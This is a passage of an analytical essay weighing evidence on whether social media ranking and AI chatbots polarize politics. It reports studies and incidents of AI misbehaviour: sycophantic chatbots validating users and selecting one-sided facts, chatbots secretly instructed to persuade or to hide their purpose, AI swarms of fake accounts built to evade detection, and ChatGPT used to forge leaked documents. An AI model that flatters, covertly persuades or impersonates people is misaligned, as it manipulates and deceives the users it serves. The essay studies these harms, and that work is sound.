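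Even the combined result calls for caution. The researchers had planned to test ten main outcomes. If the algorithms did nothing and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40 percent chance of at least one significant result. All five algorithms seemed to reduce polarization, but each was compared with the same control group, so all five would look good if that group happened to become more polarized. Still, reducing polarization was the declared purpose of four of the algorithms, so the researchers did not stumble on this result among many others.

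Stray and colleagues describe the 1.5-point change as similar to the 2.1 points found on X, but the two figures measure different things. The X study measured only warmth toward the other party. The 1.5 points are a change in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties, which can also shrink because people like their own party less. About half of the fall in the combined measure came from cooler feelings toward people's own side. If the thermometer ratings split the same way, warmth toward the other party rose by only about 0.7 points.

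A smaller effect makes sense, because most of these algorithms changed feeds less drastically than a 91 percent cut in hostile posts. People also spent less time on the altered feeds, averaging under nine minutes a day across all three platforms in the longer study. Piccardi and colleagues sent daily reminders to use X in the browser, and their participants had it open for 44 minutes a day on average. Neither extension worked on phones, where people kept seeing their ordinary feeds.

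The algorithms slightly changed how long people used the platforms each day, reducing use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but increasing it by 0.32 on X. People reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly with the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes algorithms. Their trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but their empathy for opponents and support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

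### When changing the feed changed nothing

Before the browser extensions, the best-known experiments on ranking were run by academics with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 presidential election. Stray and colleagues summarize four of them: one replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed, another removed reshared posts, a third showed people less from sources that shared their politics, and a fourth removed political ads. None had a detectable effect on polarization. Stray and colleagues also cite a more recent experiment that switched X users between its usual ranking and a chronological feed, which did not change affective polarization either.

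An expert reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain said Piccardi and colleagues' result apparently contradicted a study that a platform had approved. The contradiction is largely explained by differences in what the experiments changed. The Meta experiments changed where posts came from or what order they appeared in, which affects hostility only indirectly. A reshared post may be an insult or a recipe, and people who share someone's politics may write mostly about their children. A chronological feed still contains plenty of hostility because people follow accounts that post it. On Twitter, Milli and colleagues found a modest difference in hostility between the chronological and algorithmic feeds.

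The participants differed too. Piccardi and colleagues excluded about a quarter of the people they screened because their feeds contained too few political posts for reranking to make much difference.

If engagement-based ranking were a major cause of partisan animosity, replacing it with a chronological feed for three months should have reduced animosity at least a little, but the experiments detected no reduction. Apparently, software that promotes whatever gets reactions is much less inflammatory than software designed to inflame would be. The experiments can't rule out a slower effect, since years of exposure might have shaped people's feelings before the experiments began.

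The Bluesky experiment fits this account, although some of its results are less comforting. William Brady, who also led the original research on moral contagion, and his colleagues ran it around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 2,000 partisans to a feed ranked by expected engagement, a chronological feed, or a new feed that limited the most prolific posters, demoted toxic posts and promoted constructive ones.

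Before the election, the engagement-based feed contained 5 percent more content about political groups, morality and emotion than the chronological feed. After the election, it contained 23 percent more, and it raised perceived dislike of the other party by about 4.5 points and of people's own party by about 3.5. This is some evidence that ordinary ranking can make politics seem more hostile, even if people's own feelings change less.

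The new feed reduced such content by 6 or 7 percent compared with the engagement-based feed. Northwestern University (2026), where Brady works, presents this as a way to limit contentious posts without making the platform less enjoyable. But the feed did not significantly reduce animosity, which is unsurprising because a 7 percent reduction is far smaller than the 91 percent reduction on X. The study could also reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or larger. In the experiments on synthetic contact, that was about 4 points on the thermometer, so the Bluesky experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one on X.

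None of these experiments could test what happens when a platform changes everyone's feed. Writers and politicians would notice which posts were reaching people and adjust what they post. Stray and colleagues expect this to make calming algorithms more effective than their own results suggest. By the same reasoning, algorithms that promote hostility would also have a larger effect than the experiments suggest.

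### What continued exposure does

The effects of videos and conversations that reduce animosity usually fade within weeks. But a feed can influence people again every day, and the experiments give some idea of what this achieves.

If each day's effect added to what was left of the earlier ones, a longer experiment should produce larger effects. With a half-life of 8.5 days, as the megastudy implies, the effects would have reached only about 43 percent of their eventual level after one week. The 2.1 points of warming on X would then grow to almost 5 points if the reranking continued for months.

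Stray and colleagues found only a 1.5-point change in the gap between the parties after several months. Their algorithms were weaker and people saw less of them, so this doesn't prove that the effects fail to accumulate. But the result is consistent with *Why Depolarization is Hard*, in which repeated treatments did little more than a single one.

Their result suggests that a small effect can continue while the feed stays calmer. They suspect that by the end they were measuring a stable level, because people usually take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. But their analysis combines the surveys before the election and in January into one average effect, so it doesn't show whether the effect grew or shrank between them. Everyone still had the altered feed during both surveys, so nobody knows how long the change would last once the old feed returned.

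The experiment on X weakly suggests that hostility lasts longer than warmth. The cooling was almost as large the day after the experiment (2.48 points) as in the feed (2.56), while the warming shrank by about a third, from 3.24 points to 2.11. But the margins of error are much larger than the difference between the two patterns, and one day is too short to measure decay.

The fading of persuasive effects may not matter much for feed ranking, because whoever controls a feed can renew them every day, while a campaign that relies on separate messages has to reach its audience again each time. An average depolarization treatment lowers animosity by 5.4 points, and about a quarter of that remains after a week. If the decline is exponential, the total effect is about 27 point-days, where one point-day is a one-point change lasting one day. A feed that kept the gap between the parties 1.5 points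 smaller would match that total in 18 days and keep adding to it for as long as the platform left the ranking in place. A feed that kept people 2.5 points colder toward their opponents would reach the same total in the other direction in 11 days.

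## What ordinary chatbot use does to polarization

A social media feed influences people for as long as they keep using it, and a chatbot that people consult every day might do the same. Most of these users aren't the target of any campaign. They want to know whether a tariff raises prices or what a new law does, and any change in their politics is a side effect.

Even a tiny side effect of ordinary chatbot use could add up to more than a campaign achieves. A Pew survey cited in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) found that a quarter of American adults, roughly 65 million people, use chatbots daily. If this moved each of them by 0.01 points on a 100-point scale, the total shift, summed across people, would be 650,000 points. A campaign that got 20,000 voters to talk to its bot and moved them 3.9 points each would produce a total shift of 78,000 points. No experiment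 could detect an effect of 0.01 points, so we have to infer its direction from the effects of ordinary chatbots that are large enough to measure.

The effect of everyday chatbot use on polarization matters for premise 5, which says that defenders cannot make up the difference. If everyday use reduces polarization, defenders get some help without any effort of their own.

### Why chatbots might bring people together

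In *Pro-social media*, Matthews divides media into those that give a population a more shared picture of reality and those that split it. His main example of the first kind is American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three newscasts, and the networks had little reason to make theirs different. Social media is the second kind, because its software picks different material for each person.

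Matthews thinks chatbots resemble network television because companies train them on similar text, and a model behaves in much the same way for everyone until a user gives it context. When an immigration officer shot and killed a woman in her car in Minneapolis, people on X asked Grok whether she had tried to run him over. Grok answered that she hadn't, although Elon Musk's company built it and many of the conservatives reading the exchange wanted a different answer. Other companies' models gave similar replies.

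The philosopher Dan Williams, whom Roper (2026) quotes in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, calls language models a "technocratising force" that returns influence to experts after social media took it away. Kotran argues that this is likely to last because AI companies build mainly for businesses, and lawyers and bankers need accurate answers.

A shared view of the world can still be unfair. Matthews recalls that in 1961 the head of CBS fired a journalist for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South.

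### What the *Financial Times* simulation can show

In March 2026, the journalist John Burn-Murdoch put numbers on this argument in the *Financial Times*. He used data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, according to MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* James Rosen-Birch, who criticized the work in UnHerd (2026), describes the method. Burn-Murdoch had language models play the part of users, and gave half of them opinions taken from the survey. These simulated users discussed political subjects with each of the major chatbots. He then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average:

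$$\text{new opinion} = 0.8 \times \text{user's opinion} + 0.2 \times \text{chatbot's position}$$

All the chatbots moved users away from the extremes. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reports that Grok pulled users toward the center-right, while the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models pulled them toward the center-left.

The formula does much of the work here. If two users hear the same position, the distance between them shrinks by exactly 20 percent, whatever that position is. They can move apart only if the chatbots' positions are further apart than their own. Suppose that opinions run from −100 (far left) to 100 (far right):

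| | Left-wing user | Right-wing user | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −50 | 50 | 100 |
| Both use a chatbot at 0 | −40 | 40 | 80 |
| They use chatbots at −10 and 10 | −42 | 42 | 84 |
| They use chatbots at −70 and 70 | −54 | 54 | 108 |

In the simulation, a model that simply mirrored its users would have left the distance at 100, so the major models evidently don't do that, at least with simulated users. The simulation also suggests that it hardly matters if the left prefers GPT and the right prefers Grok, as long as both models stay near the center.

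But Burn-Murdoch assumed the 20 percent figure rather than measuring how far real people move. He justified it with the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, and Rosen-Birch objects that the chatbots in that study were instructed to persuade. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about immigration policy may read the answer and keep the same opinion.

### Chatbots that agree too much

Rosen-Birch also complains that the simulation ignores *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users and flatter them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives an everyday example. A chatbot will probably say yes if you ask whether movies are getting longer, but it will probably also say yes if you ask whether they are getting shorter. If political questions work the same way, chatbots will tell people on each side that they are right.

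Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested how sycophantic chatbots affect political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans in the first experiment rated their support for gun control and their certainty, talked briefly with GPT-4o, then rated both again. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to validate the person's view and another to challenge it. A third had no special instructions, and a control group talked about cats and dogs.

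*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made opinions 2.68 points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging one made opinions 2.28 points less extreme. The two effects on extremity are about equal in size, as are the effects of promoting and debunking conspiracy theories. The version without instructions, which is what ordinary users would encounter, did not make people significantly more extreme, but an effect of half a point could easily have gone undetected.

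The second experiment extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, using GPT-5. The third tested the effects of facts and flattery separately. When both chatbots supplied facts, a validating one made people more extreme than a challenging one. Without facts, the two had similar effects on extremity, although people still enjoyed the validation. This fits the debunking experiments, in which the AI lost most of its effect without evidence. Flattery seems dangerous mainly because a flattering chatbot also selects facts that support the user's view.

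One clear advantage of the validating chatbot is that people preferred it to the challenging one when given a choice. They also thought it was unbiased and the challenging one was highly biased.

### Sycophantic and still moderating

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found in an experiment that the sycophancy of ordinary chatbots did not push people apart. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected that it would.

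In the experiment, 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger, forecasting the stock market and supporting public policies. Participants first indicated which way they leaned. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide alone, to talk with an ordinary chatbot, or to talk with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Polarization here means the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

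The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it shrank the gap by 0.22 standard deviations compared with deciding alone. The extra-sycophantic chatbot weakened this moderating effect but did not significantly widen the gap.

A likely explanation is that people already know the arguments for their own side. Suppose someone has thought of three reasons to invest in shares and none against. A chatbot gives her five reasons for and three against, which is about the imbalance in the experiment. If the five include the three she already had, she has learned two reasons for investing and three against. Biased advice can therefore moderate people's views as long as it is less biased than their own thinking. In tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot also made people more accurate, which suggests they were learning.

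This reconciles most of the results. An ordinary chatbot includes counterarguments and either moderates people's views or leaves them unchanged, while one told to validate people can leave the counterarguments out. It doesn't explain why the extra-sycophantic chatbot failed to polarize people's decisions while the validating chatbot polarized their political opinions. People have probably heard the other side's case on gun control many times, so another argument against their view teaches them less than one about an unfamiliar investment would. Most of the 30 tasks weren't about party politics, so the 0.22 is probably too optimistic for political questions.

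Sycophancy may do more harm in personal quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that AI models endorse users' actions 49 percent more often than other people do. Participants who discussed a real conflict in their lives with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the comparison was with a chatbot designed not to be sycophantic, so we don't know whether these people ended up worse off than if they had brooded alone or complained to a friend. Still, the result counts against the moderating argument, because willingness to make peace is more closely related to hostility than opinions on gun control are.

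Commercial incentives could also change. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, expect chatbots funded by advertising to profit from validating political grievances. The evidence on what users want is mixed. They prefer a chatbot that agrees with them to one that contradicts them, but in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, the ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. Companies may already be offering close to the amount of flattery that users like best.

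### Reddit after the release of ChatGPT

Experiments last minutes, so it also helps to study what happened after millions of people began using chatbots. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) examines whether r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It covers 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people.

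Political talk changes with the seasons, so they compared the change around that date with the change around the same date a year earlier, a method called *difference-in-differences*:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{2022\text{–}23} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{2021\text{–}22}$$

The researchers scored the slant of each comment from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative) by matching its phrases to phrases each party used in Congress in 2021. For example, "gun violence" counts as liberal and "gas prices" as conservative. They scored toxicity with a model trained on human ratings, and hostility by how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate".

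Comments by liberal-leaning authors became 0.003 more liberal, and those by conservative-leaning authors became about 0.003 more conservative. Hostility fell by about 0.004 and toxicity by about 0.002. Average hostility was 0.504 and average toxicity was 0.173, so both fell by only about 1 percent. The researchers point out that the change in toxicity would move a typical comment to the mildest fifth. Such a small change can move a comment that far because most comments have nearly the same low toxicity.

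Wang and colleagues attribute the growing distance to replies. Comments that look AI-written tend to shift toward the position of whatever they are replying to. This makes replies to opponents more moderate and replies to allies more partisan, and the second effect was larger. A reply can be more polite whichever side it takes, so hostility could fall in both cases. It fell by almost the same amount when conservatives replied to other conservatives (0.0058) as when they replied to liberals (0.0055).

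This account is plausible, but the evidence that ChatGPT caused the changes is weak, especially for hostility. The United States held midterm elections on November 8, 2022, and none in 2021. If people are nastier during a campaign and calm down once it ends, hostility would have fallen that December even without ChatGPT. The researchers repeated their analysis with earlier dates, including one around the election, and found no similar change, but those tests looked at slant, not hostility.

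Another problem is that nobody knows which comments involved AI. The detector gave the average comment a 29 percent probability of being human, though people wrote most of the comments before ChatGPT was available. To study replies, the researchers ranked comments by how human they looked and treated the bottom 30 percent as AI-assisted, so that figure doesn't estimate how many really were. Comments that looked human also became less hostile. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI comments changed the forum's norms, but the end of the campaign would be a simpler explanation.

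The increase in partisan slant is more credible, because it came mostly from people who had posted little before and whose writing began to look more like AI's. But their comments may not have become more extreme. Someone who writes "gun violence" instead of "all these shootings" scores as more liberal, so the measured slant may have increased only because ChatGPT's formal prose sounds more like the language used in Congress.

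The study also measures what people wrote, not what they believed or felt. People can write politely about opponents they despise, so a feeling thermometer would be better evidence of animosity than the civility of their comments. The study covers only the first three months after the release, when users were mostly early adopters.

### People who are torn

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?*, suggest that a chatbot's effect may depend on who is asking. They built a theoretical model of an AI that tailors its political advice to each person, and distinguished what people believe is right from what they would *prefer* to be right.

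When what people believe matches what they want to hear, the AI has little reason to pander, and its advice is fairly informative. But when the two conflict, for instance when someone suspects that the government can't afford a program but wants to hear that it can, the AI in the model panders to the preference, and its messages may become extreme.

A simplified example, which is not the paper's model, shows why an extreme message might be necessary. Suppose a person thinks the right level of spending is 40, wishes it were 60, and ends up halfway between her own view and the AI's. To bring her to 60, the AI has to recommend 80. If she already thought 60 was right, the AI could recommend 60.

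This reverses the usual worry about echo chambers. A committed partisan already believes what he wants to believe, so he is at less risk than someone who is changing her mind. Egorov expects people who are torn to be the most likely to consult an AI. But this is only theory, and none of the sycophancy experiments compared people whose beliefs conflict with their wishes to people whose beliefs match them. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are slightly reassuring, because their participants were no more likely to want AI advice on the tasks where it was more polarizing.

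### Which way the default leans

Ordinary chatbot use probably leans slightly toward reducing ideological polarization. The ordinary chatbot moderated people's decisions, and on gun control it at least did not make them significantly more extreme. The Reddit data point the other way, but they concern what people post with an AI's help, not what they think after asking it a question. A forum could fill with more partisan comments while the views of the people posting them converge.

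There is too little evidence to say whether ordinary chatbot use increases or reduces affective polarization. None of these studies measured how it changes people's feelings about the other party. The best guess is that the effect is near zero. Chatbots built to reduce animosity can make people feel warmer toward opponents, but ordinary users rarely ask for help with that.

### How easily an owner could change it

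These effects can change with the chatbot's instructions. Rathje, Ye and colleagues changed only the instructions of a chatbot that had no detectable polarizing effect, and it then made people more extreme. The owner of a popular chatbot could make the same kind of change for all its users at once.

Owners can also change the political direction of a chatbot's influence. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,912 people read about two little-known events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. They then rated their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia.

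When the researchers told GPT-4o to write summaries with a liberal slant, readers of every political leaning became more liberal. A conservative slant mainly affected people who already leaned conservative. A slant widens the gap between the parties if it moves only people who already agree with it, but not necessarily if it moves everyone in the same direction. All the summaries were factually accurate, so requiring an AI to be truthful would not have prevented either effect.

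The mainstream companies haven't made much use of this power so far. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that the mainstream ones, apart from Grok, had changed little in response to shifting politics in Washington. But newer chatbots on conservative social media sites are beginning to divide the market. If many people moved to chatbots more partisan than themselves, the convergence in Burn-Murdoch's simulation would reverse, as in the last row of the table. Those users might not notice the partisanship, since people tend to think a chatbot that agrees with them is unbiased.

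## Who uses AI persuasion and whom it reaches

The owner of a popular chatbot could make it more partisan, but most owners have had little reason to. Premise 4 is that people who want to inflame conflict have stronger motives and lower costs than people who want to calm it. Only lower costs would make the technology itself offense-dominant, but stronger motives can still make a society more hostile.

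### A reason to keep the public divided

A politician may want to inflame conflict so that angry supporters turn out to vote, and a foreign government may want to divide a rival country. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) presents a model in which even a well-meaning government with no interest in anger can gain from a divided public.

The model has an *elite*, meaning whoever governs, and works as follows.

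1. In each period, the elite wants one of two policies. Which one depends on circumstances that change unpredictably.
2. It can carry out a policy only if at least half the public supports it.
3. It can pay to shift public opinion. Large shifts are disproportionately expensive, so moving opinion 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it 10.
4. Opinion stays where the elite left it until the next period.

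In the last period, the elite does nothing if the majority already agrees with it. Otherwise it raises support to exactly half, the least it needs, provided that the policy is worth more than the persuasion costs. In earlier periods, it also considers that it may later want the opposite policy, and that a reversal costs more the further opinion is from an even split. So whenever the elite moves opinion, it moves it toward an even split. Kunievsky calls this the "polarization pull" and proves that it also holds when the elite governs indefinitely.

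A two-year example with invented numbers shows why cheaper persuasion matters. Suppose the elite gains \$100 million each year it gets its way, and is equally likely to want either policy next year. Moving opinion by $x$ points costs $k x^2$, where $k$ is \$250,000, so 10 points cost \$25 million and 20 points cost \$100 million. This year, 80 percent of the public supports the policy the elite wants.

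If the elite does nothing and then changes its mind, it will have to move opinion 30 points. That would cost \$225 million, so it would give up. To keep a reversal affordable, it could lower support to some level $q$ now. Its expected spending over the two years would be

$$k(80-q)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}k(q-50)^2$$

which is lowest at $q = 70$, whatever the value of $k$. But at the original price this comes to \$75 million, and all it buys is an even chance of winning \$100 million next year. The elite leaves the consensus alone.

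If AI cuts the cost of persuasion to a quarter, a 30-point reversal costs \$56 million. The elite would be willing to pay that, so its expected spending is \$28 million if it does nothing this year. Lowering support to 70 percent first reduces that to \$19 million, so the elite pays to weaken a majority that agrees with it.

AI could also reduce the pull by making the future easier to predict. An elite that is fairly sure it will want the same policy next year has less reason to prepare for a reversal.

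### When a rival governs next

Kunievsky then adds a rival elite that always wants the opposite policy, and the two govern in alternate periods. An evenly split public is as easy for the rival to sway as for the first elite, so the first elite may do better by pushing opinion just far enough from the middle that overturning the majority would cost the rival more than the policy is worth. Kunievsky calls such positions "semi-locks".

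In the example, suppose the rival takes over next year. At the original price, an 80 percent majority is safe because overturning it would cost the rival \$225 million, more than the \$100 million the rival would gain. When persuasion becomes four times cheaper, the rival would pay \$56 million to overturn that majority. So the elite spends \$6 million to raise support to 90 percent, where overturning the majority would cost the rival the full \$100 million it stands to gain.

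| Cost of moving opinion 10 points | Support left by an elite that stays in power | Support left by an elite that expects a rival |
|---|---|---|
| \$25 million | 80% | 80% |
| \$6.25 million | 70% | 90% |

The same fall in price leads one elite to weaken the consensus and the other to strengthen it. But competition stops protecting consensus once persuasion is cheap enough. At an eighth of the starting price, moving opinion 50 points would cost \$78 million, and the rival could afford to overturn even a unanimous consensus. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, two competing elites also end up with an evenly split public when persuasion is cheap enough, because neither can make its gains last.

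These results assume that only the elite in power can move opinion, that moving it costs the same in either direction, and that nothing matters except which side of 50 percent the public is on. The most doubtful assumption is that opinion stays where the elite leaves it. In the American election experiment, only about a third of the chatbots' effect remained after a month. If shifts fade that fast, an elite gains little by spending now to make next year's reversal cheaper.

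Kunievsky also defines polarization as closeness to an even split, not as animosity. By that measure, a country split evenly over whether to change the clocks is far more polarized than one in which 90 percent of people loathe the other 10 percent. So in the model, governments have a motive to divide opinion, but not necessarily to spread hatred. An elite that wants people to keep changing their minds might even prefer them not to hate each other, since committed enemies are presumably harder to persuade.

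### Swarms of fake people

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) is the best-known warning about attackers' capabilities. A *swarm* is a group of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities, remember past exchanges, work toward a shared goal and adapt to how people respond, with little human oversight. One operator could run thousands of these accounts across several platforms. Platforms catch older bots because they post similar text at similar times. Swarm accounts could be harder to detect because each could have its own slang, interests and posting hours.

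A swarm could change opinions without winning arguments, mainly by faking agreement. People adjust their opinions to what others seem to believe, and several seemingly unconnected members of their community are more convincing than one stranger. A swarm could also harass a journalist or an election official until they withdrew from public life, which changes who takes part in a debate without persuading anybody. And it could fill websites with false stories for AI companies to collect as training data, so that chatbots trained on them would repeat them. Schroeder and colleagues suspect that a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda already does this, because its sites have few human readers and publish the same articles across hundreds of domains.

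Schroeder and colleagues use Russia's human-run Twitter campaign of 2016 as their comparison case. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held such campaigns back. This is plausible, but producing more posts might not help a campaign if they mostly reach the same small audience.

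They also give two reasons why peacemakers can't run swarms of their own. Outrage spreads better than civility, and peacemakers can't ethically use the deception and impersonation that make a malicious swarm effective. The first reason has decent support for sharing on American social media, but less for total effect. The second fits premise 4 better, because it makes the same software less useful to peacemakers than to attackers. Some attackers may welcome exposure, since people who learn that a forum is full of fake accounts trust everyone there less.

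### What foreign operators have achieved

Much of this threat is still a forecast. The observed campaigns are less impressive than the forecasts, judging by OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, an October 2026 report on Russian and Iranian ChatGPT users the company had banned.

The Russian operators ran a fake research center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for and who wrote much of the center's material, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and to script audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

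Their greatest success began in Peru. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators reported posing as a regional education authority and tricking schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. At least one school did hold such an event, and a Polish news site reported on it. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country. OpenAI considers this the widest-reaching influence operation it has found.

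This operation tried to inflame hostility between two peoples and got a politician to respond, but AI had little to do with it. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they had not caused.

AI helped the Iranian campaign more. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish the journalists' articles and pitch the pieces to editors. They placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write publishable English a few years ago. The operators also produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

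So the campaigns reached more people through established outlets than through fake accounts, which AI was expected to be especially good at running. Ben Nimmo, then an investigator at OpenAI, had made a similar point two years earlier (Michigan Public, 2024). He said AI helped operators produce and translate more material but did not solve their main problem, which was reaching people credibly. OpenAI also found no meaningful spread from a China-linked campaign that tried to exploit Americans' worries about data centers and energy prices.

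These reports cover only the operators whom OpenAI caught using its own product. A more careful group would run a free model on its own computers, where no company would see its instructions. The reports therefore show that many attackers are clumsy, but not how well the best ones do.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Domestic campaigns have far more money and don't need to hide. Political campaigns spent \$187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 American midterm elections, according to a count reported by Deck (2026). That is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies they spent less than about \$62,000 that year. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 percent of the ads.

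The true total is probably higher. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), its researchers find such ads through news reports, disclaimers and signs of AI in the pictures, so they miss ads whose use of AI is hard to spot. Most of this money would have paid for showing the ads rather than making them, so the total measures how widely campaigns used AI but is a poor measure of how much AI added.

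Many of the ads were attacks. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* finding that AI let Republicans show their opponents beside polarizing Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* describes an ad in which a lifelike deepfake of James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, reads aloud social media posts he had written years before. A rule allowing only accurate claims might have forbidden the deepfake, but his opponents could still have attacked him with the posts.

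Disclosure rules did little to restrain political campaigns. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that no federal regulation covers AI in political messages and that more than 70 percent of campaign videos that used AI did not disclose it.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the ads did not work. Campaigns doubted that the ads were very effective, and Republicans, who paid for most of them, lost badly. If the ads had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls miss for many reasons and Republicans might have done even worse without the ads. According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, growing evidence suggests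 that such ads can hurt the candidates who use them.

This evidence doesn't show whether the ads increased hostility, because an ad can lose votes for its sponsor and still make viewers think worse of both parties.

Tadepalli's figures on chatbots are more informative because they show the share of people who take part. One campaign sent voters text messages from an AI, and only 1.7 percent replied. Of those, 10 to 20 percent stayed engaged for an hour or more. Per million voters contacted, that is 17,000 who replied and 1,700 to 3,400 who had a long exchange. Getting people to talk is a problem both for those trying to inflame conflict and for those trying to reduce it. It is harder for anyone who wants people to hear out the opposing party, since many people make an effort to avoid that.

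### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

An attacker could get around this problem by hiding the persuasion inside a chatbot that people already use for other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever an economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the person's initial view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

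Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up, and few people chat about economic policy every day. That may explain most of the gap, and if so, the effect could be larger on topics that people raise more often. The experiment measured views on a policy, and nobody has run a similar one on feelings toward political opponents. Still, it is the best evidence so far about covert persuasion in ordinary use. It suggests that secrecy makes persuasion much less effective, because an attacker who hides his purpose can't easily change the subject to the one he cares about.

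A defender can say openly what the conversation is for, but the 21 points apply only to people who take part in it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive exchange. By the same reasoning, those experiments probably also overstate how much AI can help peacemakers.

Covert persuasion would matter most if used by someone who already has an enormous audience. If a 1-point shift held for all of the roughly 65 million American adults who use chatbots daily, 650,000 people would change their answer. To change as many answers through open conversations, a campaign would have to recruit about 3.1 million participants. But very few attackers own a chatbot with that many users, and anyone else would have to build one that people wanted to keep using for weeks.

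### What honesty costs

Attackers and defenders face different constraints, and these affect the cost of each point of persuasion.

Costello and colleagues found that sticking to accurate claims reduces persuasiveness much less for people who debunk conspiracy theories than for people who promote them. The Talarico ad suggests that partisan attackers also lose little persuasiveness by being accurate.

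The need for **consent** restricts researchers and charities more than propagandists. Researchers and charities have to ask people before experimenting on them, and most people decline or never answer, while a propagandist could run covert AI accounts for years without asking anyone. When a group of researchers placed such accounts in a Reddit debate forum without consent, the backlash ended the experiment. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) later analyzed the persuasive tactics those accounts had used.

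**Disclosure** can weaken AI persuasion more than the debunking experiments suggested. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who received no disclosure and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as an AI. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions. This last group also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favored stronger penalties against it.

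*Just the Facts* estimated a much smaller loss from disclosure. One likely reason is that the British participants read instructions telling the chatbot to conceal that it was trying to persuade them. An honest defender would have no such instruction to disclose, so the British experiment probably exaggerates how much he would lose by being open. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't confirm this, because they tested the whole disclosure at once.

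The label had no effect because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. The European Union has required chatbot providers to disclose this since August 2026, but a rule like that does little to protect people from an attacker, and it doesn't hinder a defender.
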